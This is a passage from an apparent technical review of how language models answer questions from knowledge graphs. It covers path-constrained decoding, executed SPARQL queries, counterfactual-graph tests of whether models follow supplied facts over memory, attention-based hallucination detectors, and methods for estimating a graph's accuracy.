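The first factor is the model's own probability. C is 1 if the text plus the new token is the beginning of at least one stored path, and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the product zero, so a path outside the graph has zero probability. This guarantee is much stronger than an instruction in a prompt.

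The mask applies only to the path. Once the path is complete, the model proposes an answer without the mask. The system produces ten paths, each with a proposed answer, and passes them to a second, general-purpose model such as GPT-4o-mini, which writes the final answer, also without a mask. In the example, the path must stay inside the altered graph, but either model can still answer "euro".

The answer can depend only loosely on the path. In a run without the mask, the model was asked where the football player JaMarcus Russell is from and wrote a path giving Tampa as his place of birth. It then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct but contradicts the path. With the mask, the path led to Mobile, but the mask did not tie the answer more closely to the path.

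Luo and colleagues report that 100% of the paths were in the graph. They checked only the paths behind correct answers, but the mask guarantees the same result for the others. Without the mask, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ had a path that existed in the graph, yet the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On that question set, the mask mostly improved the paths shown with the answers. On WebQSP, removing the mask also reduced the number of correct answers.

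On WebQSP, removing the second model lowered the share of given answers that were correct from 80.0% to 58.0%, and the share of correct answers found from 76.9% to 70.1%. The second model must have added some correct answers that the first had not proposed. It could have taken them from other entities on the paths or from memory, since the design doesn't restrict it to the paths.

A path that exists may still fail to answer the question. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the question was which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. The system wrote a real path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland and answered "Queensland". The answer key lists the electoral district of South Brisbane.

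In another of their examples, the answer is correct but the path doesn't establish it. Asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the system went from Ferguson to one of his children and from the child to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is his wife, but the path shows only that she is a parent of his child. Luo and colleagues list this as a success, and it meets their definition of faithful reasoning, which requires only that the path be in the graph. The example fails the stricter test that the answer must follow from the triples.

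The tree can also lack a suitable path. The mask then forces the model to write an unsuitable one, because it allows only paths in the tree. When the graph didn't record who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, the system answered "Ken Barlow". The two-hop limit has a similar effect because it excludes three-hop support paths from the tree, even if all their triples are in the graph. The system's F1 on CWQ was 62.4 for two-hop questions and 43.8 for longer ones.

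The paper claims "zero reasoning hallucination", but its appendix acknowledges that a path can be fully grounded in the graph and still contain a false fact. In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro confirmed on altered graphs that this method produces only valid paths, while Think-on-Graph often failed to produce a path.

### Executed queries

The remaining gap is between the path and the answer. A system can close it by letting a database produce the answer. The model translates the question into SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of triples, and takes no further part. In simplified form, the currency question becomes:

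```
SELECT ?currency WHERE {
  Paris     capital_of  ?country .
  ?country  currency    ?currency .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The database finds every way to fill them in that makes both lines triples in the graph, and it returns the values of "?currency". It returns the euro from the ordinary graph and the French franc from the altered one, regardless of what the model learned in training.

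Executing a query guarantees that the database returns everything in the source graph that satisfies the query, and nothing else. This completeness is useful for counts and lists, where a retriever may leave out relevant records.

Developers nevertheless often preferred looser designs, partly because queries fail easily. A single misspelled relation is enough to make one fail. Luo and colleagues noted in 2023 that queries written by models often could not run because of errors in syntax or meaning, and so produced no answer.

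*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reduces this risk by building the query one relation at a time. At each step, a program looks up which relations can extend the chain, so the model chooses only from relations that exist. The model keeps the best three and can backtrack if a chain turns out badly.

The paper's main example is "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" The system starts with a main chain, which leads from the entity in the question to a set of candidates:

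Best Actor Oscar → award winner → worked with → candidates

The winners in the middle remain a variable, so the database checks all 97. Think-on-Graph would keep only three, so it would miss any director who had worked only with the other 94. Some Freebase entities also have no readable name, only a code such as "m.0f4vbz" for the actor Adrien Brody. A model that has to pick entities by name may skip them, but a variable includes them.

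The candidates include Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper. The model now judges that they are the right kind of entity, directors, but that the question has a condition the chain hasn't covered. It writes the condition as a separate question, "Among all directors, who is from America?", and decides that it applies to the directors and not to the actors. The system then builds a constraint chain from the directors through "nationality" to America. The two chains together make one query:

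```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  Best_Actor_Oscar  award_winner  ?actor .
  ?actor            worked_with   ?director .
  ?director         nationality   America .
}
```

If *E*cand is the set of candidates and *E*con the set of those that satisfy the constraint, the final answer is their intersection:

*E*final = *E*cand ∩ *E*con

Spielberg is in both sets. Hooper, who is British, is only in the first, so the database leaves him out. A system that checks nationality from the model's memory could keep Hooper in the answer if the model misidentified him as American.

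The intersection also excludes any American director whose nationality is missing from the graph, so the list may be incomplete even though the graph supports every name on it.

The guarantee lapses when the system can't complete a chain, and the design has two fallbacks for this:

- **The constraint chain fails.** The system keeps the candidates from the main chain, and the model filters them from memory. Every name still comes from the graph, but the judgment that a director is American does not.
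- **The main chain fails.** The model answers the question from memory, with no facts from the graph.

The system records which fallback it used, so a developer could tell the user, which would be worth doing because fallbacks are common. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, the system averaged 0.69 on the paper's grounding scale from 0 to 1. Only a fully executed answer scores 1, so at least 31% of the answers came from a fallback.

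Developers have a reason to let the model use its memory, since doing so can improve accuracy. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations* tests a stripped-down version of its system, without constraint chains or backtracking. This version answered 57.2% of CWQ questions correctly when the model could filter candidates from memory, and 48.2% when it could not. A developer who wants the guarantee for every answer would have to let the system decline many questions that it now gets right.

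### When the query misreads the question

Even without a fallback, the database answers the query, which may not mean the same thing as the question. In the directors example, the model has to apply "American" to either the directors or the actors. If it applies the word to the actors, the last line of the query becomes "?actor nationality America". The database then returns directors of any nationality who have worked with American winners. The query runs without an error, and every name returned satisfies it.

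To catch such mistakes, the system relies on the same model to judge whether each chain is logically correct for the question. The database can't catch them because it receives only the query.

The World Series question shows a subtler version of the problem. If a database ran the relation path from *Reasoning on Graphs* as a query, it would return both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, because the graph lists both as stadiums of the Cardinals. But the question was about the home stadium. The looser system gave the better answer here, probably because its model could use information from its training.

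The same query also resolves an ambiguity without the user knowing. Someone who asks about the 1946 champions may want the stadium where the team played that year. ChatGPT, answering without the graph, read the question this way and named Sportsman's Park. Luo and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the answer key has Busch Stadium, but it is a reasonable reading of the question. The chain of relations can't express that reading because it contains no date for the stadium. A user who sees only "Busch Stadium" can't tell which question the system answered. Showing the query too would at least let the user notice that the date is missing.

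## Do models follow the supplied facts when memory says otherwise?

A counterfactual graph is one that researchers have altered so that its answer differs from the one a model is likely to remember, like the graph in which France uses the French franc. It is the cleanest test of whether a model relies on the graph, because it changes the triples that the answer should depend on. Pham and colleagues keep the question and answer options the same and alter only the graph, so they can attribute a changed answer to the graph.

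*MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for taking real facts from one set of questions and invented facts from another, because a lower score on the invented facts might only mean that those questions were harder. A fair comparison needs a factual and an altered version of each question. The model must also know the original answer, or the altered fact won't contradict anything it remembers. *FIDES* (2026) therefore asks every question without context first and discards those the model gets wrong, which was the most common reason for rejecting a question (38% of rejections).

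### ClashEval

The main experiment on knowledge graphs adapts an earlier one on ordinary text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They asked models each question alone, then with the document, then with altered versions of it. To alter the documents, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

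One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the document. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and corrected itself to 30 mg when it saw the document. It answered 45 mg when the document's figure was changed to 45, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was changed to 3, 12 or 300.

The experiment yields two error rates. Let *r*(*q*) be the model's answer to question *q* from memory and *r*(*q*|*c*) its answer with document *c*:

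Prior bias = P(*r*(*q*|*c*) is wrong | *c* is right and *r*(*q*) is wrong)

Context bias = P(*r*(*q*|*c*) is wrong | *c* is wrong and *r*(*q*) is right)

Roughly, a model with high prior bias keeps its own wrong answer when the document is right, and a model with high context bias replaces its own correct answer with a false one from the document. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and kept its own answer 32.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 followed the document 62.6% of the time, and Claude Opus only 31.3%. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time and kept its own answer 4.1% of the time.

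Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model follows a false document, because they want models to work out which source is right. Someone measuring how much models rely on supplied documents would count the same behavior as a success. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) avoids confusing what models do with what they should do by scoring separately whether an answer matches the context and whether it matches the real world.

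Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a false value less often if either the value was further from the truth or the model gave its own answer a higher probability. In the most sensitive subject area, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability was associated with a drop of 4.5 points in the model's preference for the document. A single figure for how much a model relies on documents is therefore an average over facts for which this probability varies.

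The form of the evidence also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies with apparently contradictory results. In one, models answered from memory in 47% of cases, and in the other they followed the context in 96%. The paper attributes the gap to the text supplied, since the first study only swapped a name inside a passage, while the second provided fluent text supporting the false answer. A triple is a bare statement with no supporting text, so one might expect models to follow an altered graph less often than a well-written false article.

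### Altered graphs

Dell’Oro ran this kind of test on knowledge graphs for a 2026 master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano. He started from WebQSP and removed questions with technical problems, such as an answer missing from the graph, which left 1,462. He then made four altered versions of each question's graph. A language model invented the new names, and the prompt for people's names included Benjamin Franklin as an example:

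| Alteration | Benjamin Franklin | Years | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Thomas Washington | ±3 | × 1.5 |
| Significant | Yi Zhou | ±30 | × 3 |
| Comical | Benjamjam Franklerford | ±100 | × 50 |
| Incomprehensible | a meaningless string of eight characters | ±100 | × 50 |

Dell'Oro replaced every occurrence of the original answer in the question's graph. He tested Graph-constrained Reasoning, which blocks words that would take a path outside the graph, and Reasoning on Graphs, which plans relations and matches them to the graph. In both, a small Llama 2 model trained for the task proposed the paths or plans, and a general-purpose model read the resulting paths and wrote the answer. The second model's prompt included an instruction to answer only from the paths and a warning that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible.

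He sorted the answers into three classes:

- **Adherent:** the answer matches the altered graph.
- **Resistant:** the answer matches the original graph.
- **Incorrect:** the answer matches neither.

In the currency example, "French franc" would be adherent, "euro" would be resistant, and "Europe" would be incorrect. On the original graph, every matching answer counts as adherent, so resistance is zero by definition.

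The second model was GPT-4.1-nano for all 1,462 questions and the larger GPT-4.1 for a subset of 86. Both are OpenAI models from 2025. Each cell gives the percentages of adherent, resistant and incorrect answers, in that order:

| Graph | Graph-constrained, nano | Reasoning on Graphs, nano | Graph-constrained, GPT-4.1 | Reasoning on Graphs, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 / 0 / 13 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 88 / 0 / 12 | 91 / 0 / 9 |
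| Slight | 64 / 10 / 26 | 50 / 21 / 30 | 60 / 13 / 27 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| Significant | 52 / 11 / 37 | 39 / 20 / 41 | 57 / 8 / 35 | 40 / 31 / 29 |
| Comical | 63 / 10 / 27 | 42 / 25 / 33 | 62 / 14 / 24 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| Incomprehensible | 24 / 21 / 55 | 7 / 35 / 58 | 41 / 17 / 42 | 14 / 57 / 29 |

Both systems followed the graph much less often after even a slight alteration. With only 86 questions, most of the GPT-4.1 figures are uncertain by about ten points either way, so they don't show that the larger model follows the graph better. Under Reasoning on Graphs, it was, if anything, less likely than nano to follow the graph. A larger model can answer more from memory. Without any graph, GPT-4.1 answered 76% of its questions correctly, while nano answered 58% of the full set correctly.

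Comical names did better than significant ones under Graph-constrained Reasoning with nano, and Dell'Oro doesn't explain why. Perhaps "Benjamjam Franklerford" is still recognizable as the answer to a question about Franklin, while "Yi Zhou" looks like a mistake.

Dell'Oro also tried Think-on-Graph, in which the model explores the graph one hop at a time. It found no path for about 77% of questions with nano and about half with GPT-4.1. When it found a path on an altered graph, at most 7% of answers were adherent. But the comparison is unfair to Think-on-Graph because its prompt, unlike the other two, invited the model to use its own knowledge.

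### Missing paths and wrong answers

A model can follow an altered fact only if it receives that fact. Dell'Oro called a path correct if it contained a shortest route between the question's entity and an answer. Reasoning on Graphs supplied at least one correct path for 87% of questions on every version of the graph. It plans with relations alone, so changing the entities did not affect this rate. Of its individual paths, 49% were correct and 16% did not exist in the graph.

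Graph-constrained Reasoning supplied at least one correct path for 95% of questions on the original graph, and for 91%, 88%, 93% and 85% on the four altered graphs. Its model writes the names of entities as well as relations, and it seems to have avoided some strange names by choosing other paths. So what is familiar to the model can affect which facts reach the final step, even when every path exists in the graph.

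Missing paths explain only a small part of the lost adherence. When the prompt contained at least one correct path, nano's adherence on the altered graphs was 70%, 59%, 68% and 28% under Graph-constrained Reasoning, and 56%, 45%, 47% and 8% under Reasoning on Graphs. Between 75% and 86% of nano's failures to adhere on those graphs occurred even though the prompt contained a correct path.

The classes of answers suggest that memory explains only some of these cases. When a slight alteration lowered nano's adherence under Graph-constrained Reasoning by 23 points, resistant answers rose by 10 points and incorrect ones by 13. With a significant alteration, adherence fell by 35 points and incorrect answers rose by 24. Under Reasoning on Graphs, resistant answers accounted for more of the loss, from about half to 70%.

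Some of the incorrect answers may have come from the graph. Graph-constrained Reasoning gives the model ten paths, and on the altered graphs more than a third of these were incorrect, so the model could have picked an entity from one of them. Other incorrect answers may have come from memory. When Dell'Oro asked for Niall Ferguson's wife without a graph, the model answered "Amanda Ferguson". If it repeated this name after seeing an altered graph, the answer would count as incorrect because it matches neither version of the graph. Resistance is therefore a minimum estimate of how often the model used its memory.

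Another breakdown helps to separate conflict with memory from the general difficulty of reading odd data. Dell'Oro divided the questions that had a correct path by whether the model had answered correctly without the graph. If memory were the only problem, the altered names should do little harm where the model didn't know the answer. Here is nano's adherence with the original graph and with a slight alteration:

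| | Knew the answer | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 95% → 72% | 84% → 67% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 93% → 57% | 76% → 54% |

The drop was 6 and 14 points larger where the model knew the answer, which fits a conflict with memory. But most of the drop also occurred where the model apparently had no right answer in memory. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong and judged 44 right, so the division is rough and many questions in the right-hand column belong in the left-hand one. The true effect of memory is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

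The altered names may have caused part of the remaining loss. The thesis prints the same prompt for altering places as for altering people, and this prompt asks for a first and last name. About a third of the questions have places as answers. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if Dell'Oro used that prompt for places, the graph might state that someone was born in "Thomas Washington", and such an implausible birthplace could lead a model to give another answer.

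Dell'Oro also calculated the two ClashEval rates, using only questions with a correct path. Prior bias for nano was 16% under Graph-constrained Reasoning and 24% under Reasoning on Graphs. For the three alterations that produced readable names, its context bias was 59% to 72% under the first system and 46% to 57% under the second. ClashEval reported a context bias of 60.8% for GPT-4o, which is similar to his results. He gives GPT-4o's rate as 31.3%, but that is the figure for Claude Opus. The models and instructions differ too much for a strict comparison, but these results don't suggest that writing the evidence as graph paths makes a model follow it much more reliably than it would follow a text document.

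### Newer models

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and several studies from 2026 test newer ones, though none of them uses Dell'Oro's altered graphs. The closest in design is by Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*. They took a football database with linked tables of players, clubs, countries, games and transfers, and made a second version in which they exchanged facts such as capitals, stadiums and citizenships. They wrote 214 questions and asked each one of both versions. Some need only one row of one table. Others require a join, which means following an identifier from one table to another, much like a hop in a graph. The hardest also involve comparing, counting or ordering by date. These are the percentages of correct answers on the real data and then on the altered data:

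| Model | Single lookup | Join | Join with further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97 → 98 | 92 → 72 | 59 → 45 |

All four models read a single altered value almost perfectly, but they did worse on altered data when they had to combine facts. The samples are small, so GPT-5.4-Mini's ten-point loss on joins amounts to only eight questions out of 79. Wang and Liu inspected explanations for the changed answers and often found the model citing real-world facts that the tables contradicted, which supports their view that memory was responsible. But they did not ask the questions without the tables, so they can't tell which facts each model knew or how many of the errors were ordinary mistakes.

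*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that each draw on a table, a text and part of the Wikidata knowledge graph, with one entity altered in each source. In one example, a table gives London as the capital of France, a text places London in the USA, and the next step uses an altered triple about the USA. A model that relied on real-world facts at any step would usually reach the wrong answer.

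DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, gave the right final answer to 85% of these questions, and GPT-5, from 2025, to 77%, so these models can follow several false facts in a row. Chu and colleagues also asked for the chain of reasoning, which matched the expected entities only 65% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 53% for GPT-5. Grok-4.3 gave the right final answer 79% of the time, but its chain matched only 35% of the time. In one case DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong entity halfway and still reached the right answer. A user may find an error in the stated path even when the answer follows from the data. Chu and colleagues did not run the same questions on unaltered data, so their results don't show how many of the wrong answers came from memory.

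Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They asked nine open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, to write out sets of triples as sentences. Some sets were true, some were made counterfactual by swapping in real entities, and some had invented entities. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentences from counterfactual triples scored only 0.05 lower for faithfulness than those from true ones. Even the sentences from triples with invented entities, which contradict nothing the models could remember, scored 0.03 lower.

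The task is easier than answering a question, since the model doesn't have to search for or combine facts. The facts were also obscure ones about Czechia and Slovakia, chosen because models were unlikely to have learned them. When asked to sort the triples into true, counterfactual and invented, the best model was right 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A model can't knowingly correct a false fact if it doesn't recognize it as false. Some models did correct a famous fact. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, received triples dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote the true year, 1620.

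Kochelka and colleagues also showed that grading with a language model can easily lead researchers to overestimate the conflict. They graded the sentences with Kimi K3, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same sentences, the penalty for counterfactual triples was three to four times larger. Kimi K3 agreed better with human graders, but it too scored sentences with true content more leniently than they did, by a margin several times the size of the measured effect.

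Instructions to rely on the supplied facts have had very different effects. Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat all triples as authoritative, and scores hardly changed. Canedo tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no facts in the prompt. They scored 0.299 out of 1 when he allowed them to use their own knowledge and 0.035 when he told them to use only the provided facts. So models can largely hold back what they remember when the prompt contains no facts, but this doesn't show that they would do so when the graph contains a false answer.

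Some models also follow context when they shouldn't. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible conflicting information.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The newer models they do include have little trouble with single altered facts, and their remaining failures are mostly on questions that combine several facts. This weakness matters because answering such multi-hop questions is a main reason for using knowledge graphs.

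### Looking inside the model

The tests so far compare inputs with outputs. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, looked inside the model for signs that it is failing to use its triples. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads weight earlier tokens and draw information from them, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks hold much of what a model remembers from training. The paper defines one score for each part.

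The first, Path Reliance Degree (PRD), measures where the model's attention goes while it writes the answer. Let *S* be the tokens of the triples on the shortest path from the question's entity to the correct answer. For the question "What genre is the movie *Titanic*?", this path is the triple (Titanic, has genre, Romance). For each layer, head and answer token, add up the attention weights on *S* and subtract the weights on everything else. PRD is the average of these differences:

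PRD = average of (attention on *S* − attention on all other tokens)

The attention weights add up to 1, so PRD runs from −1, when none of the attention is on the path, to 1, when all of it is. The median in the data was 0.727, or about 86% of attention on the path.

The second score, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), measures whether the content of the triples is reflected in the model's internal state. At each answer token *t*, the model has a list of numbers **h***ₜ* that represents its current state. The same model turns each triple *i* on or near the path into a similar list **g***ᵢ*. The score finds the triple closest to each token and averages over the *T* tokens of the answer:

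SAS = (1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* max*ᵢ* cos(**h***ₜ*, **g***ᵢ*)

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Li, Han and colleagues read a low SAS as a sign that the model is relying less on the triples and more on its memory, and a high PRD as a sign that it is relying on a shortcut and neglecting other evidence.

They tested this on 5,000 answers by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to one-hop questions about films. Each prompt contained 20 triples, always including the shortest path. An answer counted as hallucinated if it didn't match the answer key closely enough. Dividing the answers at the median of each score gave these hallucination rates:

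| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| **High PRD** | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| **Low PRD** | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Low SAS went with more errors, as expected. PRD is harder to interpret. The group with low PRD and low SAS did worst, so when SAS was low, more attention to the path went with fewer errors. This makes sense for one-hop questions, where the shortest path is normally the triple that gives the answer, so attention to it is hardly a shortcut. On average, though, hallucinated answers had a slightly higher PRD than correct ones.

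Li, Han and colleagues then trained a detector to flag hallucinated answers. They report that the full detector had an AUC of 0.834 on Llama-2-7B and 0.853 on Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-2-7B, the detector flagged 52% of the hallucinated answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

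However, the full detector also used surface features of the text, such as its length, repeated words and the number of commas. When it used PRD and SAS together without these features, the AUC was only 0.657 and 0.673. PRD by itself was close to guessing, at 0.550 and 0.507. For Llama, a simple baseline that measured how far the answer's meaning was from the question's scored 0.691, higher than PRD and SAS combined. Much of the detector's success therefore seems to come from the surface features.

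The detector would also be hard to use in practice, because both scores depend on the shortest path to the correct answer, which a working system doesn't know. The paper nevertheless describes the detector as needing no labeled answers.

The labels limit what the scores can show about memory. A model that ignores the triples and remembers the right genre counts as truthful, and one that faithfully repeats an error from the graph counts as hallucinating. Li, Han and colleagues altered no facts, so they couldn't check whether answers with low SAS came from memory. Measuring SAS on a counterfactual graph, where resistant answers are known to come from memory, would test this directly. Multi-hop questions and larger models would need separate tests.

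Even a strong correlation would not show that low alignment causes the errors. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Some have done this with individual attention heads, after finding that certain heads favor the context and others favor memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore not a reliable way to make a model follow its graph.

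## How do errors and bias in the graph reach the answer?

The more closely a model follows its graph, the more its answers depend on what people and programs have stored there. If a design keeps the model from answering from memory, the model also can't use what it remembers to correct a false triple.

### Errors that a faithful system repeats

Some values stored in a knowledge graph are wrong, and others are out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from how many obscure facts they know, reports an audit of 557 questions taken from Wikidata. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Wikidata also still placed the headquarters of Roku, a video-streaming company, in Los Gatos, although Roku moved to San Jose in 2019.

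Programs that build graphs from text can also misread a relation, as with the sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize. *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a report did not find a link between "Drug A" and a higher risk of stroke, but the extracted triple records one. Human editors misuse relations too. For example, Wikidata credited Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it.

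Two more faults come from combining or shortening triples that were true to begin with. A program may merge two entities that share a name, and a retriever may drop the date that limits a fact. Here is one example of each fault, with the answer a faithful system would give:

| Fault | What the model receives | Faithful answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | (Makran Medical College, founding year, 2015) | 2015 | 2017, according to Wikipedia |
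| Stale value | (Roku, headquarters, Los Gatos) | Los Gatos | San Jose |
| Two entities confused | (Paris, capital of, France), (Paris, located in, Texas) | The capital of France is in Texas | It is in France |
| Lost qualifier | (Croatia, currency, kuna), without its end date | Croatia uses the kuna | It uses the euro |
| Misread relation | (Drug A, associated with, higher stroke risk) | The report links the drug to strokes | The report found no such link |

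Every answer in the third column follows from the triples, so a test of faithfulness would pass all five.

The error in the Paris example is hard to catch because each triple is true of some city called Paris, so someone who checked the triples one at a time might accept both.

Facts can need qualifiers other than dates. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes datasheets for electronic components that list several similar values for different operating conditions. An engineer may find a value that looks right and stop searching, even though a different one applies. A triple that stores the value without its condition can lead to the same mistake.

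Sometimes the qualifier is missing from the graph itself. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a count of Wikidata statements that share a subject and relation with other statements but lack a qualifier that Wikidata's rules require. They make up 0.24% of all statements, or more than a million. Many may be true, but a reader can't tell when or under what conditions each one holds.

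People can also insert false facts on purpose, and a faithful system repeats those too.

### Estimating a graph's accuracy

Researchers define the accuracy of a graph as the proportion of its triples that are true. If the graph has *M* triples and *τ* of them are true, its accuracy is

*μ* = *τ* / *M*

This is accuracy against the world as human judges see it, and has nothing to do with a benchmark's answer key. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of triples by hand, so researchers estimate *μ* from a sample. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, describe the usual procedure:

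1. Draw a small random batch of triples.
2. Have people look for evidence and label each triple correct or incorrect.
3. Calculate the share of correct triples so far, and an interval around it.
4. Stop if the interval is narrow enough. Otherwise, draw another batch.

Suppose the judges have labeled 200 triples and found 180 correct. The estimate is 0.90, and the textbook formula for a 95% interval gives

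0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.04

The graph's accuracy is therefore probably between 86% and 94%.

The textbook formula breaks down for very accurate graphs. If the first 30 triples are all correct, the square root is zero, and the formula returns 100% with no uncertainty. In a shorter conference paper, Marchesin and Silvello (2025) warn that this happens often in practice, because real graphs tend to be nearly 100% accurate. Their Bayesian remedy assigns probabilities to a range of possible accuracies and updates them with each label. If every accuracy is equally likely at the start, 30 correct triples out of 30 give a 95% interval from 0.05^(1/31), or about 0.91, to 1.

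The number of triples that people must check to estimate a graph's accuracy hardly depends on the graph's size. For an artificial graph of 101 million triples with 90% accuracy, Marchesin and Silvello needed 114 labels on average to estimate the accuracy to within five percentage points. They assume that it takes 45 seconds to identify the entity a triple is about and 25 seconds to check the fact, so checking several facts about the same entity saves time. On a DBpedia sample, doing so raised the average number of labels from 182 to 222 but cut the work from about 3.5 hours to 2.6.

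Since errors cluster, a single accuracy figure for the whole graph isn't enough. *KGEval* recommends a separate estimate for each relation, but every relation then needs its own sample.

### Published estimates

Marchesin and Silvello use labeled samples from three well-known graphs. Two of them are YAGO, which combines facts from Wikipedia and other sources, and NELL, which contains facts that a Carnegie Mellon University program extracted from web pages.

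| Graph | Subjects in the sample | Triples labeled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO2 | People, organizations, countries, films | 1,386 | 99% |
| NELL | Sports | 1,860 | 91% |
| DBpedia, 2015 version | Many, including history, business and science | 9,344 | 85% |

With samples this large, chance alone would move the figures by less than two points in either direction. The bigger problems are that the YAGO2 and NELL samples date from 2017 or earlier and the NELL sample covers only sports, so the table can't be used to rank the graphs.

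The DBpedia labels come from *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) and describe a version of the graph that was already nine years old. The paper's method gives priority to facts that are useful to applications, so the 85% may differ from the accuracy of DBpedia as a whole. If it did apply to every triple, and errors were independent, 28% of two-triple paths would contain at least one error.

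The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that Wikidata's reliability varies by type of fact. In web checks of obscure entries, the place where a river ends was right every time, while the pass rate for film directors ranged from 67% to 100%. This is a reason to distrust any single reliability figure for Wikidata. The audit doesn't provide a better one, because its rates rest on only about 120 checks and obscure entries probably get less attention from editors than popular ones.

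Comparing a graph with another graph is cheaper than paying judges, but mismatched entities can distort the results. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) used a program to compare 76 facts written by language models with Wikidata. The program found 36 matches and 26 contradictions, and it could not check the other 14. The researchers inspected the contradictions and found that 24 arose because the program had matched a name to the wrong entry. Correcting these errors raised the share of confirmed facts from 58% to 97% of the 62 that could be compared.

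Language models are also poor substitutes for human judges, at least when they judge from memory. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, asked four open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 whether triples were true. On the DBpedia sample, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the correct triples and rejected 82% of the false ones. The share it accepted overall would be

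0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 ≈ 0.47

So someone who trusted this model would estimate DBpedia's accuracy at 47% rather than 85%. In the earlier DBpedia study, language models tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy instead. No standard correction will fix the error, because its direction depends on the model and the method.

Marchesin and colleagues make better use of the models by combining their votes to sort entities into groups with similar scores. People then label a sample from each group. Poor votes increase the work needed but do not bias the estimate. On real graphs, this method reduced labeling effort by 11% to 54%.

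### Errors in extracted graphs

When a model writes the graph from documents, researchers can measure a second kind of accuracy: whether each triple agrees with its source text. The 2.4% anomaly rate in *A Tale of Two Graphs* is one such measurement. Most of those anomalies did little harm because the paper's system revises the graph as it reads more documents. Only seven of the 6,014 triples were anomalous and guided a search before the system could correct them.

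Other extraction methods do much worse. Qiao and Dick turned 20 datasheets into graphs in two ways. When a model read a whole datasheet and wrote the graph in one pass, 76.1% of the extracted properties were faithful to the datasheet. Their own method raised this to 98.8%. It splits the document into pieces, keeping each table whole, and extracts properties from each piece. The model then proposes changes to the graph, such as merging duplicates, and an ordinary program carries them out, so the model never has to copy the data again.

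The one-pass graphs were also less complete. They fully covered only 10.5% of the properties that the piecemeal method found, while the piecemeal graphs covered 83.6% of the faithful properties in the one-pass graphs.

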